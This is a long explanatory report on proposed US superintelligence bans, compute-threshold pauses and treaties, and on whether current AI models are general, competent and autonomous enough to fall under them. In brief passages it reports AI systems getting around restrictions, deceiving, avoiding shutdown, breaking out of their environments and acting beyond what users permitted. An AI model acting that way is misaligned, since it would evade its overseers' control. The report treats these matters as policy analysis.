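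The ban would affect more AI research if it covers AI that helps researchers, not only AI that replaces them. Casar said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as happening without human input. In the release, he spoke of "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". But The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes restrictions on systems that "could help create" superintelligence, which could include a coding assistant that speeds up an AI researcher's work. OpenAI already rates the GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT as "High" for AI self-improvement on its own scale.

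Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the most direct criticism on this point, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' press release largely supports this. In the version the Orlando Advocate carried, they say AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create viruses never seen before and automate research to build smarter AI. These abilities closely resemble the traits on the bill's list. However, the sponsors do not name the models, and some of the incidents they have in mind involved systems inside AI companies. Their statement is therefore strong evidence that AI with the banned traits exists, but weaker evidence that the versions of Claude or ChatGPT that customers use have them.

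Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reported. He is right about small and specialised systems, but his answer concerns the pause and does not address the objection about dangerous traits. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, which leaves open whether it would prohibit the most capable ones.

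It is less certain what would happen to a released model with one of these traits. HK01 and Roll Call describe a ban on such systems, while Tom's Guide and The Standard describe restrictions. The sponsors' summaries somewhat support the milder reading. The bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities" but the "destruction" of superintelligence. A company whose chat model could help to design a weapon might therefore have to retrain it or take it offline until it was safe, and could perhaps then sell it again. According to Tom's Guide, the department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

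The ban on superintelligence offers no such second chance. It applies to developing and deploying superintelligence and, according to HK01, to owning and funding it. None of the sponsors' summaries mentions an exemption for systems already on sale. If a court found that Fable 5.2 exceeded people in most domains, Anthropic could not defend itself by showing that it had released the model before the law took effect. It would have to stop selling the model, and the department would supervise the model's destruction.

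The penalties would make companies cautious about models near the limit. According to The Standard, people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit its assets, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". An executive who thought there was a one in ten chance that a model met the definition might well withdraw it without waiting for a ruling.

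### The pause on advanced AI

The bill would also pause most work on "advanced" AI systems, which it generally defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. The head of the new department would adjust this figure every year. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued the safety rules the bill requires. Until then, according to The Standard's account of the House bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that had not already been released. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model further training, for example to improve its answers about tax law.

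Under the pause, unlike the ban, a product's release date would determine whether people could use it. If the pause had begun on 15 November 2026, Anthropic could have kept selling Claude Fable 5.2 because it had released the model six days earlier. OpenAI could not have released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, even though the two models score equally on Epoch AI's index. This assumes that both models are above 10²⁵ operations, which is very likely.

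Fable would have stayed on sale, but Anthropic could not have improved it. If Sol is above the limit, OpenAI could not have tuned it to make the GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT, even if it had released Sol in time. A university could not have fine-tuned a large model whose weights it had downloaded. The word "modify" might also cover adding a new scaffold, because the bill regulates systems and a scaffold is arguably part of one. On that reading, OpenAI could not have connected a released model to new tools during the pause.

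This rule could also conflict with the department's task of removing dangerous capabilities. Companies usually stop a model from helping with weapons by fine-tuning it, which the pause would forbid for large models. Unless the bill makes an exception for safety work, a company that found a dangerous ability in a released model could take the product offline or perhaps add a filter outside the model, but could not retrain the model.

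Models already released might face further restrictions after the pause. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing it to the public. Tom's Guide reports that they would also need authorisation to distribute qualifying models. If "distribute" includes continuing to sell an old model, the protection for released products would end with the pause. If it covers only new products, a company could keep selling an old model without approval but might need approval for its next update.

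### Which models exceed 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations?

The pause applies from 10²⁵ operations, and MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at 10²⁴. Developers do not always publish their totals, but a common formula gives a fair estimate for many language models. It multiplies six by the number of weights the model uses per token (a word or part of a word) and by the number of training tokens.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and later used as the basis for the first ChatGPT, is below both limits. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) puts its training at about 3 × 10²³ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 whose weights anyone can download, falls between the two. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) gives 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4, at about 2 ×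 10²⁵ by Aguirre's estimate, is above both limits. So is the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) puts at 3.8 × 10²⁵.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models it believed were above 10²⁵. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rarely publish figures for their best models, but Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon are very likely above 10²⁵, since a leading model already was in 2023 and the largest developers have since bought far more computing power. Cheaper models such as Sol are less clear cases, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's output, and the sponsors' summaries do not specify whether the large model's training would count towards the small one's total, as it does in Aguirre's plan.

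DeepSeek claims in its report that V3 performs about as well as the leading closed models of its time, some of which probably used several times as much computation. The Sanders–Casar pause would therefore leave some efficient models alone while freezing less efficient ones that were no more capable.

### Where the bill stands

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November, HK01 reported. Both bills were still in committee after the election, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, wants her party to make the pause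 and the ban a priority on the first day of the new Congress.

As of December 2026, neither bill is law, and both will lapse if they have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors would then have to introduce new bills, and they could change the definition again. Democratic control of the committees would make a hearing more likely. President Trump could still veto a bill that passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams.

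Some people who support a ban on future systems do not support this bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Some employees of AI companies did endorse it. The Los Angeles Times reported that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that "a ban on superintelligence development would be a positive change for the foreseeable future". He was talking about systems that companies might build, and the sponsors usually explain the bill in the same terms.

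### MIRI's draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. They want to stop development before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system could help produce superintelligence faster than governments could react. The limit is far below the compute used to train the largest existing models, but people could continue to use those models.

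To apply this limit, an inspector would need to know how much computation a training run used and when it took place, not whether the model is general, competent or autonomous. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the limit, so a company could keep running its existing copy but could not train the same model again from scratch. A new model above the limit would be illegal even if it could only predict the weather, unless the treaty made an exception.

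The treaty also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, since a developer could otherwise keep improving a released model. A business could still fine-tune a model on its own documents, which usually takes far less computation. The Sanders–Casar pause would make the same work on a large model illegal, however little computation it took.

To enforce these limits, countries would have to track AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. An H100's theoretical top speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so someone who hid 16 of them would need two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at that speed, and in practice much longer.

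The treaty's FLOP limits, like any limit on training, do not count what a scaffold adds to a released model. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, and this ban could affect present models more than any other part of the treaty. A company might lawfully run a released model for its customers but break the treaty by using the same model to look for better training methods. Applying the research ban requires a judgement about what the work is for, which the FLOP limits do not require.

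### Broader calls for a ban

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign.

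The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is a much higher standard than the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. A model that beat every specialist in 12 of the 20 fields in the earlier example would exceed people in most domains, but not in essentially all of them. A current model with serious weaknesses also falls outside the description, even if it is brilliant at mathematics and programming. The statement covers only the development of superintelligence, not the withdrawal of existing products. But its organisers wrote it for the public to sign, and it contains no test for a regulator to apply and no penalties.

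*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport, 2024) is a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. It would ban superintelligence and three kinds of AI that might lead to it or escape control: AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the environment its developer runs it in, and AI whose behaviour no one can predict or limit. Regulators would also license advanced models and keep their general ability below a superhuman level.

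This plan is more likely than the statement to affect present models. The clearest case is its condition on AI that improves other AI. An agent that helps engineers write training software arguably meets it already, even if it is nowhere near superintelligence. But the plan is mainly aimed at improvement too fast for people to follow, so it may be more likely to allow assistants that work under supervision. If an agent got out of a test environment, that would be evidence that it could break out, whatever its scores in other fields. Because these conditions concern what a system can do, they seem to apply to released models as well as new ones.

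Andrea Miotti, the first author, founded ControlAI, a campaign group that also backs a British proposal. In September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in Britain and the United States would ban superintelligent AI, and linked them to growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. A British ban would not cover current models if its definition were like the Future of Life Institute's, but it could cover many of them if its definition were like the first Sanders–Casar wording.

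In March, Sanders also drafted a ban that needs no definition of superintelligence. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Companies could keep selling every current model and train new ones in their existing data centres. The bill would limit how much computing capacity they could add in the United States, whatever they planned to use it for.

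The main proposals compare as follows. For the Sanders–Casar bill, the entries follow the sponsors' descriptions and press reports.

| Text | Test | Is autonomy required? | Models already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban, 3 September | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily do so after changes; or could disempower humanity | Not for general ability; in effect yes for disempowerment | No stated exemption |
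| Sanders–Casar ban, 23 September | Exceeds people across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Not for general ability; probably yes for disempowerment | No stated exemption |
| Sanders–Casar rules on precursor traits | Dangerous abilities such as help with weapons, deception or avoiding shutdown | Only for some traits | The department could order changes or a shutdown |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Training of at least 10²⁵ operations | No | Stay in use, but nobody may modify or fine-tune them |
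| MIRI draft treaty | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or further training above 10²³ | No | Stay in use |
| Superintelligence statement | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No | Not covered, since the ban is on development |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, AI that improves AI, AI that can break out, or AI that no one can predict or limit | Only for some conditions | Apparently subject to the same conditions |

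## Are present models general and competent enough to count?

Present models pass Aguirre's tests for generality and competence. By his examples, GPT-4 was general enough in 2023 and o3 was competent enough in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since. Most other proposals use a different standard. The amended Sanders–Casar bill covers a system that exceeds people in most domains, and the superintelligence statement describes one that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. To apply either standard, a regulator would have to decide what counts as a domain, which people to compare the model with, and how much weight to give its weaknesses.

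### Broad in subjects, narrower in abilities

Nearly every chat model since GPT-4 can answer questions on an enormous number of subjects, including contract law, bread-making and organic chemistry, because developers train these models on text about almost everything people write about. These models can also often do usable work on tasks nobody trained them for, such as sorting complaints by a scheme the user has just invented. Such a model is general by any test that counts the subjects or kinds of request it can handle.

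A test that counts mental abilities is harder to pass. A new employee remembers last week's meeting, gets better at the job over several months and can find the meeting room again. A plain chat model struggles with all of this. Its weights don't change with use, it has no body, and it has usually been worse at tasks involving pictures and space than at those involving words.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult", and scores two chat models against that standard. Its list of abilities is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research into which abilities tend to go together in people's test results, and which most major intelligence tests now follow. The paper divides human cognition into ten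 domains, each worth ten points so that breadth counts, and adapts tests designed for people. A score of 100 per cent means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
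| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
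| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, so a model that passes Aguirre's test of breadth can fail badly on this one. GPT-5 scored zero only in long-term memory storage, but it also scored zero on some tasks in other domains. All four of its points for visual processing came from perceiving and generating images, and it earned none for reasoning about space or scanning a complicated picture. It also earned none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

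*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives some of the measurements behind these scores. Adam Khoja is one of the 33 authors. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent and people averaged 88.9. On MindCube, which tests memory for where things are, GPT-5 scored 59.7 per cent, also below the human average. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did little better than chance. Top models also scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual pattern test when given the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the remaining weakness in reasoning is mostly a problem with visual perception.

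These scores are more than a year old. In August 2026, the official page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers still use the framework. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses its ten domains to model how AI might affect human thinking. Current models are surely better than GPT-5 in some domains. OpenAI's own score for understanding images rose by half even between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. If a current model is no worse than GPT-5 in any domain and still scores zero for memory storage, its total must be between 57 and 90 per cent.

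Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will have released a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. A model with perfect scores in the other nine domains would still need half marks for memory storage to reach 95, so his forecast is largely about memory.

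Better knowledge doesn't necessarily mean fewer hallucinations. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* compares two models from late 2025, both since overtaken. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54 per cent of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, while the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 43 and 58 per cent. Gemini's two figures add up to more than 100, so the hallucination rate presumably covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. On those, Gemini usually gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know.

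### Does memory software count?

Whether a current model still deserves a zero for memory storage depends on whether the examiner tests the model alone or the whole product. Developers commonly make up for the lack of lasting memory in two ways. One is to give the model a very long context window (the text it can take in at once), so that it can reread everything that has happened so far. The other is to store notes and documents outside the model and have software look up the relevant ones before each answer.

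Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that rereading takes too much computation for work that lasts weeks, and that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for learning from experience. In *Continual Learning*, the blogger chrhenning gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. A written log would solve that problem, but it would not improve the robot's gardening over time.

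In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind favor testing the whole product, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work inside and because results for a bare model would not represent how it performs in use. They acknowledge that this awkwardly makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if using a calculator made a person more intelligent.

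For a ban, it makes more sense to test the whole product, because the notes an assistant keeps affect what it can do to the public. Aguirre applies the same reasoning to autonomy with his phrase "can easily be made to". An assistant with stored notes would probably earn some of the ten points for memory storage, since many of the tasks only require recalling a story, an address or a set of formatting rules. The tasks are a weaker test of whether a system gets better at a job over months, which is the kind of learning that notes are least likely to provide. A developer could therefore raise the memory score considerably without solving continual learning.

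Aguirre's generality test does not require lasting memory, so none of this changes its result. Memory matters only if the wording of a ban requires the full range of human abilities.

### Ninety per cent or zero

A model that scores 100 per cent in nine domains and 0 in memory storage has an average of (9 × 100 + 0) ÷ 10 = 90 per cent, which sounds close to AGI. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because one score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the same case and write that such a system would suffer from a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total, and they accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

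Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets excellence in one ability make up for complete failure in another. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory. He instead proposes a family of means with an adjustable exponent, *p*. To calculate each mean, he raises every score to the power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Low scores count for more as *p* falls. The geometric mean replaces the formula at 0, and at −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati's summary score is the average of these means over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

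On this summary score, GPT-5 gets 24 per cent and GPT-4 gets 7 per cent. Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, but only because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its unadjusted geometric mean is 0.

A legal limit based on the geometric mean would be unstable, although Fourati is right that an average can make a model look more complete than it is. He considers a case in which GPT-5's memory score rises from 0 to 30 per cent and nothing else changes. Using the published domain scores, its average would rise from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 54. If a ban applied above a certain geometric mean, a company could switch off a very capable model's memory, which would reduce its geometric mean to zero, and sell it legally.

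A minimum score for each ability would create the same loophole. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), an agent reaches a given level only if its worst result in each family of abilities clears a threshold. The imaginary model with nine perfect scores would fail. This is a sensible way to decide whether a machine has everything a human mind has, but a poor way to decide whether it is dangerous, because a system with no lasting memory may still be very good at breaking into computers.

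The result also changes if physical skills count. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a formula that gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and half to the average of several cognitive abilities. A chat model with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch, so the same model would lose no points for lacking a body. The superintelligence statement refers to "cognitive tasks", which excludes manual work. If the Sanders–Casar bill does not limit its "domains" in a similar way, a developer could argue that nursing and plumbing should count too.

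### How DeepMind grades breadth and performance

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which grades AI systems separately on performance and generality. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), they defined performance as how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". Their grid has one column for narrow systems and another for general ones. In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts, "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

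The rows of the grid are levels of performance. A Competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. To reach one of these levels in the general column, a system has to meet the standard across most tasks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a Virtuoso in the narrow column. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) places the general systems of 2024 at only the lowest level, "Emerging AGI".

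By this definition, generality depends partly on performance. If an examiner raises the threshold from the median to the 99th percentile, the same model counts as less general because it meets the threshold on fewer tasks. A statute that uses "high generality" as a criterion without specifying a level of performance leaves that choice to the regulator.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the grid for treating systems as either narrow or general. They instead use five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. This scale would be more useful to someone drafting an AGI ban, since almost every system at issue would fall in the grid's "general" column. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares the two schemes, notes that physical skills increase a system's generality but are not required for it.

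DeepMind's framework from March 2026, which Burnell and colleagues present as a further step, replaces the levels with a profile of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these basic faculties. Examiners would use private test questions and have an independent body check the results. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the percentage of them that the system outperformed on each faculty.

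A system that scored below the human median on even one of the ten faculties would have a significant weakness. One that scored above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. Even in the last case, the authors would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They illustrate their method only with hypothetical systems, and they consider existing tests inadequate, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

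The two DeepMind documents also compare models with different groups of people: skilled adults in the 2023 grid, and adults with a secondary education in the 2026 sample. A model that programs about as well as an ordinary professional would be near the 50th percentile of skilled adults, as the 2023 grid requires for Competent. The same model might be above the 95th percentile of the 2026 sample, because most adults with a secondary education cannot program. A law that used "human-level" programming as a threshold would cover very different models depending on which group a court chose.

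Hendrycks et al. and DeepMind's Burnell et al. each list ten abilities, but the lists differ. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, which together make up a fifth of the Hendrycks total, but neither is a separate ability on DeepMind's list. Whether a model passes in "most" domains therefore depends on how the examiner defines the domains.

### What recent test results show

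ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to learn an unfamiliar task. It is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore each one, work out its rules and goal, and then plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, two models from earlier in 2026.

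GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, did far better in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7 per cent with a standard scaffold, which works the same way for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compress long histories. The standard scaffold allows a fairer comparison between companies, while the second is closer to what OpenAI's customers can get from the product.

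These results support the case for testing whole products. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With OpenAI's features, its score was always at least 96.7 per cent. A regulator who tested only one setup could easily misjudge what the same model can do.

ARC Prize also compared how many actions Astra and people needed to finish each level. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median for those who finished. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels. The median excluded people who failed the level, so it probably set a standard somewhat above the average person. The result is strong evidence that a current model has a "significant ability to learn new tasks", at least within a session.

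Astra's performance on the ARC Prize games doesn't show that it has the full range of human abilities, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test. An expert quoted in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI has to be general.

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence of expert-level competence. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the original problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Very few mathematicians could match Astra's score across so many specialities. But mathematicians also have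 to find worthwhile questions and develop new theories, which problems with known answers do not test.

Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects. Specialists wrote its roughly 2,500 questions at the edge of their fields, each with an answer that is easy to check. Burnell and colleagues cite it as a test of problem solving, which is one of their ten faculties. Despite the range of subjects, even a perfect score would therefore be evidence mainly about that faculty, and a model could do very well without other abilities, such as remembering the questions the next day.

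Present models are less competent at using computers. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks in ordinary computer programs. The score shows substantial ability at on-screen work, though Astra failed more than a quarter of the test. Without human results on the same tasks, the score does not show whether Astra is better than a typical office worker.

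*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, compared models' finished work with that of human professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced people from the same occupation judged the work without knowing which was the model's. In the first results, the best model's work was as good or better in just under half of the comparisons, and models have improved since. However, the test gives models well-defined tasks with the necessary material already gathered, so even higher scores would not show whether they can work out the task from a messy situation and gather the material themselves, which is a large part of many jobs.

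### Average adults, professionals and top experts

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several definitions of AGI to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the *Levels of AGI* grid, the ten-domain framework and a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. An economic definition gave no clear result because there was too little evidence on whether AI could replace workers.

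Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025. His result for skill learning should be rechecked because it relied on an earlier ARC test, on which the best competition entry had reached only 24 per cent. His main finding does not depend on that result. The word "many" makes the claim easy to satisfy, and the three unmet definitions all require more than success at many tasks.

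A similar pattern appears when the comparison group and the required breadth vary separately. The table gives a rough judgement of whether the best models of late 2026 pass on mental tasks, where passing means doing at least as well as the comparison group.

| Required breadth | Average adult | Typical professional | Top expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad range of domains | Yes | Very likely | Doubtful; the best evidence is in mathematics |
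| Most domains | Very likely for subjects, uncertain for mental abilities | Uncertain | Unlikely |
| Essentially all domains | Probably not, because of memory and spatial ability | No | No |

The top row is close to Aguirre's competence test and to the first wording of the Sanders–Casar bill. The bottom right cell is close to full AGI. Two proposals that claim to ban "human-level AI" could therefore fall at opposite corners of the table, and only one would cover current products.

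The standard in the bottom row is the hardest to meet because one important weakness is enough to fail it. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers the standard that people would rather hire an AI than a human for almost any job, and concludes that AI clearly does not meet it. He rejects the reply that models are already intelligent enough and lack only the right scaffold. Some of the gaps look to him like gaps in skill, and he argues that if nobody has built the right scaffold, AGI does not yet exist. This is a reasonable description of the present, but a statute that covers what a model can easily become would need a different answer, because a competent programmer might be able to build a missing scaffold in only a few days.

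The middle row matters most for the amended Sanders–Casar bill, and its result depends on what "domain" means. If domains are subjects such as law, chemistry and history, a current model very likely beats the average adult in most of them. If they are mental abilities, the evidence is much weaker. GPT-5 got full marks in two of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, and a model would need full marks in at least six to meet their standard in most domains. Their "well-educated adult" has also mastered every domain they test, which is a higher bar than having a degree.

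Even six perfect scores would not show that a model "exceeds" human performance, because each domain is capped at ten points and a model gets no extra credit for outperforming a well-educated adult. A model that solves research mathematics gets the same ten points as one that can reliably do school algebra, geometry and calculus. DeepMind's proposed percentiles would measure how far a system surpasses ordinary people, but a court would need the model's actual results and would still have to choose whether to compare them with a sample of the public or a sample of specialists.

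## Are present models autonomous enough to count?

Agents built on present models probably pass Aguirre's autonomy test, which covers any system that can do many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or can easily be made to. They can work on a software project for days while one person checks the method and the results. But people still decide what the agents work on. Anthropic measures how much of its AI research Claude does, and has found no part that runs without people. These facts could matter in court, because drafters use "autonomous" to mean several things.

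### Three meanings of autonomy

"Autonomous" can mean that a system finishes a long task without help, that it acts without anyone approving or watching its steps, or that it chooses its own goals.

Autonomy can mean working without help, working without supervision, or choosing one's own goals, and a person or machine can have one kind without the others. A builder who renovates a kitchen without asking the owner how to tile the wall is working without help. If the owner is abroad and nobody checks on him, he is also unsupervised. He chooses his own goal only if he decides the house needs a second bathroom and builds that instead. A thermostat runs unsupervised for years but never does a long task, and a doctoral student may choose her own research question but need help with it every week.

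An agent can also lack supervision because its user turned off approval requests through an ordinary product setting, or because it went beyond what its user or developer permitted, which is a failure of control.

Most of the texts don't distinguish between these meanings. Aguirre's executive summary describes autonomy as "independence of action", which could refer to any of them. The test in his appendix is more precise, combining unaided work with a lack of significant oversight and leaving out goals. Sanders's phrase "capable of operating independently beyond our control" is mainly about supervision. S. 2938 refers to "long-term autonomous operation", which emphasizes duration but doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if a person watches it throughout.

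### Grading autonomy by what the user does

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they leave to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. It also cites the levels of driving automation, which show that regulators and industry can build rules on such a scale.

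*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designs it to operate without its user's involvement. The paper names each of its five levels after the user's role. It illustrates them with a hypothetical user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since the release of ChatGPT. The model, its tools and the computer it works on stay the same at every level.

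| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises documents while the user plans and leads the research | Full control of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then does its share of the tasks | Can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise | Can pause the agent and request changes |
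| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs approval | Can approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Can read the logs and switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised all day, which makes it highly autonomous, but it can do very little. An agent that has a browser and many other tools but asks its user before each important step has more agency and less autonomy. A ban aimed at harm has to consider both. Aguirre's test partly does this by referring to complex actions that matter in the real world.

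Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The examiner sets a pass mark and runs the agent without help. If it reaches the mark, it is at level 5. Otherwise, a standby user begins to approve or refuse its actions, then offers advice, and becomes more involved in each round until the agent passes. Suppose the mark is 80 per cent. An agent that completes 60 per cent of the tasks alone but 85 per cent when a user supplies passwords and approvals is at level 4. At a mark of 90 per cent, the same agent would need more help and would be at a lower level.

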